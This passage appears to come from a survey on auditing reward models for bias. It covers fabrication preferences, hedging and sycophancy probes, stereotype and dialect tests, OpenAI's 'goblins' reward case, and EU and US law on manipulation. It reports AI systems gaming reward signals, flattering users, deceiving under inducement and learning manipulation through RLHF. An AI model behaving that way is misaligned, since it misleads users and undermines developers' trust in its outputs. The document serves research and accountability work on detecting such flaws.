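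Across three reward models, only 38–48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35–38% of suggestions from GPT-4o without this training. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but a plausible explanation of why a reward model scored an answer highly is still more likely than not to fail when tested.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use the same kind of editing to search for preferences that nobody has thought of. They start with a narrow topic, such as questions about plausible but made-up events. A language model reads sampled answers and their scores, then proposes features that might be raising the scores. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the score on average but a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually judges the answer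 worse for it. The researchers try variations of the most promising features in further rounds, then run a statistical test on new prompts for those that remain.

They examined an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the company Skywork that led the public leaderboard at the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, ten of which held up in the final test. One was that putting three spaces between words raised the score on questions about politics.

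The search also suggested that, on questions about made-up events, the reward model was rewarding uncited quotations attributed to a named official. The researchers then tested invented details in general by hand. Adding them raised the score by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. So before anyone trained a language model on it, the researchers had good evidence that this reward model favoured fabrication on questions of this kind.

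If the search's judge favours the same kind of reassurance as the reward model, the search never counts that preference as a bias. The researchers also steer the search away from features that would take major rewriting to add or remove, which probably include misleading arguments that run through a whole answer.

### Controlled changes and statistical tests

One pair of answers that a reward model scores badly is easy to find and proves little. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether altering the text makes a reward model's scoring systematically worse. It starts with pairs in which one answer is known to be better and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability that the reward model gives to the better answer, before and after altering the text.

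They make ten kinds of change. Five affect the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link and typing errors. The other five affect the answers: synonyms, greater length, structured formatting, translation, and translation combined with both greater length and structured formatting. None of these should alter which answer is better.

For each kind of change, the auditor has a list of drops in probability, one per pair. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. If the average drop is 6 points and the standard deviation is 12, the effect size is 0.5. To see whether chance could explain the result, the auditor randomly flips or keeps the sign of each drop, repeats this many times, and counts how often the altered data are at least as bad as the real data. If that happened in 9 of 999 rounds,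 the p-value would be (9 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1%.

If a reward model had no weaknesses and an audit ran ten independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would still give a false alarm 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues therefore use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures an audit reports. The standard procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank, from 0.5% for the first of ten to 5% for the last. Their version groups the tests by whether they change prompts or answers, and loosens the thresholds for the group that seems to contain more real failures.

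They audited 26 reward models on chat data. Their summary says that 21 failed on both groups of changes, but their detailed results show 15 that did, seven that failed only on changes to the answers, and four that passed everything. Either way, many reward models seem to depend heavily on particular wording, since translation significantly weakened 22 of the 26 and synonyms weakened 20. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

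Zang and colleagues also used each of ten reward models to train two language models, one on clean data and one on data containing similar changes. The worse a reward model did in the audit, the worse the language model trained on the changed data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. They picked the five reward models with the lowest risk and five with high risk, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would across a random ten. The comparison covered logic, accuracy and depth, but not flattery or deception.

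A reward model could pass this audit and still favour dishonest answers. The test measures whether the model's preferences stay the same when the wording changes, so a model that reliably chose flattery in any style or language would look stable unless the test data labelled flattery as worse. But the statistics would work just as well for other changes. For example, an auditor could add a sentence in which the user states a false belief and measure how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls.

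Tests that change one feature at a time can also miss a feature that selecting with the reward model would spread. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes four reward models that, in a direct test, tended to score answers lower if they contained a certain keyword. The researchers then used them for best-of-N sampling from a language model whose answers with the keyword also happened to be better written. All four gave those answers higher scores on average, so selecting with any of them would still have spread the keyword.

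### Removing a bias from inside the network

An auditor with access to the network itself can examine how it arrives at a score. Just before the final step, a reward model summarises the prompt and the answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in the hidden states of five reward models.

To find hedging, they took questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two ways. One began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the other stated the answer directly. They averaged the hidden states for the hedged answers, did the same for the direct ones, and subtracted. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that points from direct answers towards hedged ones. They then removed that direction from every hidden state h before the network turned it into a score:

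new h = h − (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the hidden state extends in the hedging direction, so the formula subtracts that much and leaves the rest unchanged.

An invented example with two numbers shows the effect. The first number measures how correct the answer looks, and the second measures how hedged it is. The score is the first number minus twice the second.

| Answer | Hidden state | Score before | Score after removing hedging |
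|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and direct | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but hedged | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong and direct | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

At first, the direct wrong answer beats the hedged correct one. Once the second number is gone, correctness decides.

The real reward models behaved much like the invented one. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 30.6 in one model. They also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, although the hedged ones are more honest. Removing the direction brought the average drop in accuracy close to zero. Afterwards, the models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they got right, but generally preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

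The same method also reduced bias about length. An old reward model from OpenAssistant favoured long answers, a long-standing complaint about reward models, but most of the newer ones had overcorrected and favoured short answers. One from the Allen Institute for AI chose a concise correct solution over a wrong one 81% of the time, but a long correct solution only 56% of the time. Removing the length direction raised the second figure to 76%.

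These changes barely affected the models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, which was 70.1% before and between 69.3% and 70.1% after. Fein and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the repair is safe. It also means that a high benchmark score is poor evidence that a reward model treats honest uncertainty well. The best of the five models scored 89% on that test but had a hedging penalty of 27 points.

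### Why sycophancy resists the same repair

Fein and colleagues then added to each question a line in which the user suggested an answer. They used only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, so an inability to recognise the right answer can't explain the results.

| Reward model | Endorses the user's wrong answer | Endorses the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
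| Skywork, built on Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, built on Llama, 8 billion parameters | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, built on Llama, 8 billion parameters | 58% | nearly 100% |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Even the best of these models abandoned a correct answer about a quarter of the time after a suggestion from the user. The three Skywork models shared a training pipeline, so the differences among them probably come from the language models they were built on, including their size. The Allen Institute's model is much newer than OpenAssistant's, but hardly less sycophantic.

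The researchers tried the same repair, removing the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. On one set of questions, this reduced how often the larger Qwen-based model endorsed wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But when the user supplied the right answer to a question the model got wrong on its own, the model accepted it only 17% of the time, down from 57%. On mathematics, the repair made the Allen Institute's model endorse wrong suggestions more often (89%, up from 76%) and accept correct ones less often (28%, down from 96%).

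Hedging is easy to remove because a reward model loses little by ignoring the phrase "I'm not entirely sure". Agreement is harder to remove because users are often right, so what they say is evidence. The repair can't discard the harmful part of agreement unless the network represents it separately from the helpful part.

To check this, Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states and measured how often each ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 50% is chance. Classifiers for hedging scored 81–100%. After the researchers removed a single direction, new classifiers scored only 52–56%, so that direction held nearly all of the signal. For sycophancy, they trained classifiers to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. These scored only 49–77% to begin with, so there was no clean direction to remove.

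Spotting a hedge requires only reading the wording, but telling good agreement from bad requires knowing the answer to the question, which makes the second test difficult to apply in practice. Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement has the same problem.

Fein and colleagues worked mostly with questions that have a checkable answer. An auditor must also name a bias before building pairs of examples for it. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used on preference data, can suggest features from the reward model's hidden states without the auditor naming a bias first. *SAFER* (2025) used one to identify features related to safety, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used one to detect and correct unreliable preferences without retraining. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) addresses the risk that training may simply exploit another bias after a single feature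 is repaired.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published one case in which inspecting a reward explained a habit that millions of people had seen. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

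With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, and users and staff noticed. This time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

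The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Its designers had wanted playful language and had unknowingly rewarded mentions of these creatures too.

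The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The formula for ideal RLHF training doesn't predict this, because it adjusts the answers to each prompt separately. A real language model uses the same network for every prompt, so a habit learned under one set of instructions can appear under another. OpenAI also describes a loop in which the model's outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, became examples for later fine-tuning. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many more mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

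An auditor examining the Nerdy reward before training could have found the preference only by thinking to test for it or by searching broadly enough to come across it. A rubric summarising a whole domain would probably have included playfulness and left out the goblins. None of Reward Auditor's ten changes involves creatures, and a probe works only if someone has already named the bias. The investigators knew which words to look for because people had already noticed them. Goblins are easy to notice, but users who receive a reassuring falsehood have much less reason to report it.

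OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees spotted the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to leave them out.

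## Testing a reward model for fairness and moral judgement

OpenAI found the goblins by noticing an odd habit and tracing it back to a reward. An auditor can also start with a norm, such as treating men and women alike, and check whether a reward model's scores are consistent with it. The auditor must first turn the norm into text that the reward model can score, and how they do this strongly affects the results.

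### From a norm to a pair of answers

The auditor prepares two answers to the same prompt that differ in one respect, then compares the scores the reward model gives them. If the norm being tested determines which answer is better, the model is right when it scores that answer higher. If the norm requires equal treatment, neither answer is correct, and the auditor checks whether the model tends to favour one kind of answer across many pairs.

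In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) built such pairs from five existing collections for testing language models.

| Collection | Example of a pair | Preferred answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretel (safety) | A safe and an unsafe reply to a risky request | The safe reply | 1,183 |
| Moral Stories | Jerry can't find his toothbrush, and either buys a new one or uses his partner's | Buying one | 1,000 |
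| ETHICS | A reasonable and an unreasonable excuse in the same situation | The reasonable excuse | 24,920 |
| StereoSet | A Hispanic professor is either a legal citizen or an illegal immigrant | The one that avoids the stereotype | 2,123 |
| Winogender | A technician tells a customer that "she" or "he" can pay in cash | None | 240 per comparison |

The Moral Stories prompts leave out the norm, so a reward model must already have learned, for example, that people don't share toothbrushes. But each answer also describes the outcome. In the toothbrush example, a colleague compliments Jerry on his teeth in one answer, and his partner throws him out in the other. A reward model that merely favoured happy endings would do well on this pair. Winogender has far fewer such confounds, because usually only the pronoun changes between versions.

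### Accuracy, margins and log-odds

For pairs with a preferred answer, *accuracy* is the share in which that answer scores higher. Guessing gives 50%.

The *score margin*, the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, shows how strongly a reward model favours one answer. Auditors can't compare margins between reward models, because developers use different training methods and each model ends up with its own units, even though the Bradley–Terry formula should fix the scale. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared "she" with "he" across 60 occupations, the average size of the margin was 26.975 for the reward model Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. Comparing these figures directly would make Eurus-RM-7B seem more than 13,000 times as biased.

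*Directional log-odds* avoid this problem by counting only which answer wins. They use the formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to raters' choices, log(p / (1 − p)), but here p is the share of pairs in which version A scores higher than version B. The log-odds are zero when each version wins half the time, about +0.41 when A wins 60% and about −0.41 when A wins 40%. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would change every margin but not the log-odds. However, a reward model that always preferred "he" by a tiny margin would look extremely biased, although so small a gap would have little effect in training unless the optimisation pressure were very high.

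### What the reward models preferred

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and 11 were language models whose training on comparisons gives them an implicit reward. They studied five of the dedicated models closely. These five had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and all had scored well on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

These five reward models chose the safe reply in 84–92% of the Gretel pairs and the norm-following action in 88–95% of the Moral Stories. On ETHICS they scored 70–75%. No reward model came first on more than one of these tests. Eurus-RM-7B was the best of the five on Moral Stories and the worst on safety, while INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score, came first on none of them. Within the safety test, four of the five did worst on discrimination.

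The stereotype results need more care because opposite biases can cancel. Suppose an auditor tests 100 pairs about race and 100 about gender. The reward model scores the anti-stereotype higher in 60 of the race pairs (log-odds of +0.41) and 40 of the gender pairs (log-odds of −0.41). Over all 200 pairs, it scores the anti-stereotype higher half the time, so the overall log-odds are zero and the model appears unbiased.

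Something very close to this happened with Skywork-8B, the most downloaded reward model in the study.

| Category | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the reverse of either. On race, seven leaned towards stereotypes and seven leaned against them. Perhaps the people and models that produce preference data check more carefully for racial stereotypes than for ones such as nurses being women, but the study can't show that.

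A reward model can also avoid stereotypes because it fails to favour answers that make sense. StereoSet includes an irrelevant sentence for each example, such as one about a bruised knee after the introduction of the professor. Four of the five reward models scored the stereotype above the irrelevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs, as they should. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes best, preferred the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. Another model, trained on data designed to remove bias, did so 69% of the time.

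Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-8B was almost perfectly balanced between "she" and "he" on Winogender, with log-odds of +0.033, yet it chose the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of StereoSet pairs, more than any of the other four models. Opposite preferences cancelling out may partly explain this. A reward model that preferred "he" for half the occupations and "she" for the other half would look balanced on Winogender overall, even if every choice followed a stereotype.

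### The effect of wording

All five reward models seemed surprisingly poor on two parts of ETHICS. INF-ORM-70B was right on 98% of pairs about character traits, but only 48% of those about commonsense morality and 42% of those about which of two situations is more pleasant.

The low scores were largely due to the prompts. For commonsense morality, every prompt asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, and each answer was a first-person account of someone's behaviour. Such an account doesn't answer the question, so the reward model was comparing two strange answers. About half of the pairs also combined unrelated texts. Ghazaryan and Dönmez matched the pairs properly and tried a prompt that asked for a description of a morally acceptable action. On the matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy was 0.394 with the old prompt and 0.996 with the new one. With the new prompt, all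 five reward models scored at least 0.959. A similar change raised INF-ORM-70B's accuracy on the pleasantness pairs from 0.417 to 0.693.

An auditor who stopped at the first result would have reported that a leading reward model couldn't tell right from wrong. But the prompt's wording doesn't explain all the poor results, because the reward models stayed close to chance with either prompt on long Reddit posts about moral dilemmas.

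Changing the prompt wording also changed the stereotype results. When the prompt told InternLM2-7B to continue the text, the share of pairs in which it preferred the irrelevant sentence fell from 56% to 13%, and it went from avoiding stereotypes to slightly favouring them. Skywork-8B's preference for "he" on Winogender dropped from 73% of pairs to 61%. Some of these choices are so close that rounding errors can decide them. Scoring identical text in batches of a different size reversed 2–20% of Winogender choices, depending on the reward model. An auditor therefore needs to test several wordings and repeat the run before treating a small preference as real.

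### Benchmark rank and bias

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on a public leaderboard. To test whether higher-ranked models are also fairer, Ghazaryan and Dönmez calculated rank correlations for the 24 models in their study that had RewardBench scores. A rank correlation is +1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one reverses the other and around zero when they are unrelated.

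| Compared with RewardBench score | All 24 models | The 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, Moral Stories and ETHICS | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The figure of −0.37 suggests that better-ranked models are worse on gender, but it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), and it is positive among dedicated reward models. The negative figure for the full group probably comes from its many lower-ranked language models, which have hardly any gender preference. The safest reading is that rank is a poor predictor of gender bias.

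The correlations for race and religion are firmer, but they mostly reflect differences between families of starting models. Within a family, a higher RewardBench score was not associated with improvement on either. A developer who switches from one Llama-based reward model to a higher-ranked one therefore has little reason to expect fewer racial stereotypes. All of these correlations also come from the original prompts, since Ghazaryan and Dönmez tried the new wording on only five models.

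### The same answer from a different person

Besides varying what a text says about a group, as stereotype tests do, an auditor can keep the text the same and vary who seems to have written it. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on public preference data and then put a short label such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of an answer. One model, trained on votes from a Reddit forum for legal advice, was given two copies of the same answer and preferred the one with the woman's label to the one with the man's 90% of the time. It normally agreed with the human votes on 79% of pairs, but agreement fell to 61% when the worse answer was labelled "I am a woman" and the better one had no label.

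Much of this is probably a general preference for personal statements, because even "I am a man" beat no label 93% of the time. On Anthropic's data, where machines wrote the answers, the reward models preferred answers without a label. Kumar and colleagues started from language models with different preferences about these labels, and training on the same data made those preferences similar, so the comparisons seem to matter more here than the starting model.

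To fix this, Kumar and colleagues made three copies of every comparison, added randomly chosen labels to both answers and kept the original human choice. The labels then had much less effect on accuracy, and the reward models remained almost as good at predicting people's choices between unlabelled answers.

In real use, information about a person is more likely to be in the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a Skywork reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described somebody white or male. The increase was larger for answers that had been written in response to such prompts, so the reward model may be favouring different kinds of answer for different people. An equal increase for every answer to a given prompt might have been harmless, because it would not have affected training.

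Demir and colleagues remove the effect of the constant by scoring both answers under the same prompt. They take the answer written for a man, change the words that refer to him so that they refer to a woman, and score it under the woman's prompt beside the answer written for her. They also labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the two people should get the same advice, following a policy developed with experts. A question about cancer screening, for example, may need a different answer for each sex, but a question about a spreadsheet doesn't.

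Biased scores can affect the output of a model trained on them. Demir and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in answer quality between demographic groups. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, audited reward models for image generators and found that optimising for their scores sexualised women and reinforced stereotypes about gender and race.

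### Groups that ask different questions

People from different groups don't always send the same prompts, so Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, use a definition of fairness that allows the prompts to differ. If the answers for two groups are equally good, a fair reward model should satisfy

|average score for group 1 − average score for group 2| ≤ ε

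where ε is a small tolerance. Their groups were researchers in eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science. For each field they collected 2,000 papers, used a request to write an abstract for the title as the prompt, and had eight reward models score the real abstract. All eight gave significantly different averages to different fields. Out of 28 possible pairs of fields, at least 23 differed for every reward model.

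These results are weak evidence of unfairness. Abstracts by experts in different fields may differ in quality or clarity. More seriously, each abstract answers a different prompt, and the constant that Demir and colleagues had to remove can vary from prompt to prompt. A reward model could therefore give economics answers lower scores throughout and still rank every pair of them correctly.

Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the top two on RewardBench had the smallest gap between fields relative to their average score. That ratio depends on the zero point of a reward model's scale, which is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9% without changing any preference. By their other measure, which compares the differences between fields with the variation within them, the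 top-ranked reward model was the second worst of the eight.

### Dialect

Dialect is a better test case, because an auditor can change the form of a text while keeping its meaning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used published rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench examples from White Mainstream English into African American Language, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated the prompt and both answers, so the same answer should still have been the better one. Accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, by four percentage points on average, and the fall was significant for 12. In one case, a reward model correctly favoured refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN. After translation, which mainly dropped the word "is" from the question, it favoured the answer that revealed the PIN.

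All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream version of an answer above the translated one, even when the prompt was in African American Language. But the translation rules may partly explain this, because speakers had rated the output of one set of rules as only moderately natural, at about 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. These texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, so they are not an ideal test either.

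Results for newer reward models are also mixed. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten of them reasoning problems in both standard and African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight scored the two versions significantly differently, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the reward models scored the standard version higher for problems about algorithms and the African American version higher for problems about logic and planning. Yang compares scores across two prompts, so some of the difference may again be an arbitrary constant. The drop in accuracy that Mire found is more convincing because it depends only on how a reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt.

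It is also debatable whether a reward model should favour replies in the user's own dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language considered a chatbot less trustworthy if it used that dialect than if it used standard English.

### Do standard tests cover deception?

None of these collections measures whether a reward model favours answers that deceive or manipulate the user. Gretel comes closest, with categories that include fraud, disinformation and political manipulation, but in those examples the user wants help deceiving other people and the safe reply is a refusal. A reward model could reliably penalise help with a scam and still reward flattery about a user's own business plan. Moral Stories has a similar limit because it tests how a reward model scores a character's behaviour, not whether it favours answers that are honest with the user.

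General benchmarks don't fill the gap. *RewardBench 2* (2025) covers factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and treating equally correct answers alike. Its factuality section would catch an invented fact, but probably not a model's false claim that every test passed when it had run only two of forty. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its small classifiers, trained on a reward model's hidden states, can show that those states encode whether an answer is correct, but not whether correctness raises the score.

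Tests for sycophancy come closer to measuring deception. Fein and colleagues' tests measure agreement with a user's wrong answer, which is a form of deception when the reward favours it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used edited answers to test for sycophancy, vagueness, jargon, length and structure, and compared reward models' choices with people's. The choices differed most over vagueness and jargon, but also substantially over sycophancy. Because the comparison uses human preference as the standard, a reward model that favoured flattery as much as people do would pass.

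Researchers have built direct tests of deception and manipulation, but for language models rather than reward models. *DarkBench* (2025) checks chatbots' answers for manipulative patterns, such as fostering a sense of friendship to keep people using the product. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models in 28 professional scenarios and found that all of them deceived more when given an inducement. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, strategic deception is harder to measure than falsehood because the tester must detect a goal behind the output. An auditor of a reward model can avoid that difficulty by checking only whether the misleading answer scores higher. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measures almost exactly this, the probability that a reward model scores a deceptive answer above an honest one,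 but it does so within one experiment and doesn't provide a standard test set.

An auditor could build such a set as Ghazaryan and Dönmez did, by pairing answers that people have judged manipulative with honest versions of the same length and tone. Without that matching, the auditor could easily conclude that a reward model favours deception when it is only giving hedged answers lower scores.

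## The view that the developer must answer for the reward

An auditor could use a test set to show that a reward model scores manipulative answers above honest ones. They still wouldn't know who decided to train a product on those scores, whether that person had seen the test results, or what happened to the product's users. On this view, the audit should also answer those questions, because the company that chose the reward model, unlike the model itself, can compensate people and change how the model is trained.

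A reward model's scores cause harm only when somebody uses them. The harm then depends on developer choices that can't be seen in the scores, such as how much weight to give them relative to other rewards and how seriously to take testers' doubts, as with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 2025.

Auditors who take this view examine who chose the reward, what evidence they based the choice on and what resulted. Many of the auditors' standards come from law, which applies mainly to organisations and to what their products do to people.

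### The EU's ban on manipulation and deception

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into seriously harmful decisions. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide the ban into four conditions. For example, a chatbot that praises a user's plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant would break the ban only if it met all four.

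First, the ban applies only if a company places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The chatbot meets this condition, but a reward model that stays on the developer's own computers probably doesn't. The Act excludes research, testing and development before release, when developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a product. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, so the ban may well cover a trial of a new version on a small share of users.

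Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough to include manipulation that nobody planned. One of its examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, whatever its developer intended. The Commission treats deception the same way, since a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance.

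A model whose falsehoods are incidental, such as one that sometimes invents facts, may fall outside the ban if its developer has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. An audit of the reward could help to decide whether the falsehoods are incidental. If the reward model scores praise for the restaurant plan above a warning of equal warmth and length, the developer will find it hard to call the praise incidental.

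Third, the technique must materially distort the person's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities can act before this happens, because a likely effect is enough. The guidelines draw on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The ban could therefore cover the true but misleading statements that Liang and colleagues found most damaging in their simulated shop.

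Authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system affects. When a system tailors its manipulation, they may consider a particular person instead. Without that option, a chatbot that treated 98% of users well and encouraged the other 2% to harm themselves might pass.

The last condition is significant harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing all one's savings would probably qualify, but most flattery, such as overpraising a user's poem, would do too little harm. A clearer case in the guidelines is a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise without rest or water, when some users can be expected to follow the advice and become seriously ill.

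A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the decision and the harm. Authorities ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures to prevent it. They judge this objectively, so a company should gain little by choosing not to test its reward.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so high. Its guidelines are not binding, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The bans took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. It is therefore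 still unclear how a court would treat manipulation learned from a reward.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm ECIJA, *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package on AI*, the new bans cover child sexual abuse material and sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Neither ban applies to deceptive answers in general.

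### EU rules on data and documentation

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess credit, apply more directly to the reward. The text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 requires developers of these systems to examine how they collected and labelled their data, and to state what they assume the data measure. This duty would seem to cover preference data. A developer would then have to defend the assumption that the answer a rater chose was the better one, which research on limited evaluators challenges.

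The same article requires developers to search for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Training on users' ratings fits that description, because users are rating the model's own answers. Developers must also test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. A company that has already said how much sycophancy is too much will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

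These duties do not yet apply. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An ordinary chatbot is also not a high-risk system unless somebody uses it for one of the listed purposes.

The Act has a separate documentation rule for general-purpose models, which include those behind most chatbots. Annex XI of the 2024 text lists what developers must record for the authorities, including the main design choices and what they set the model to optimise. This is the closest the Act comes to explicitly requiring a record of the reward. The authorities can request the record, but the public has no right to see it.

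The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Under that heading, the code mainly covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A company could assess that risk thoroughly and still miss a reward that favours flattering individual users about their private lives.

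### US law on deception, discrimination and companion chatbots

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a matter likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and the harm can be much smaller than the EU's ban requires. A shop chatbot's false claim that a television has 8K resolution could break this rule even if the customer loses only the price of the television.

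The FTC can also demand information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. Questions like these could lead an investigator to examine the reward, although the law concerns what the consumer was led to believe.

Discrimination law also starts from results. The best-known test is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring and promotion. If the share of applicants selected from one group is less than 80% of the share selected from the group with the highest rate, the agencies treat that as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer interviews 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test.

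A reward model only scores answers, so it has no selection rate, and whether the final system passes a selection-rate test depends on how the developer uses the scores. Suppose a language model recommends half of the applicants in each group for interview. A reward model gives recommendations and rejections the same score when the applicant is a man, but scores a recommendation 0.2 points below a rejection when the applicant is a woman. The table shows the effect of ideal RLHF training with this reward model.

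| Optimisation pressure | Men recommended | Women recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| β = 1 | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| β = 3 | 50% | 35% | 71% |

The ratio falls below 80% at a β of about 2. An auditor who saw only the 0.2-point gap could not tell whether the hiring tool would pass.

The rule is only a screening test, and employers can try to justify a disparity as necessary for the job. In April 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. The order did not repeal the Civil Rights Act, under which individuals can also sue.

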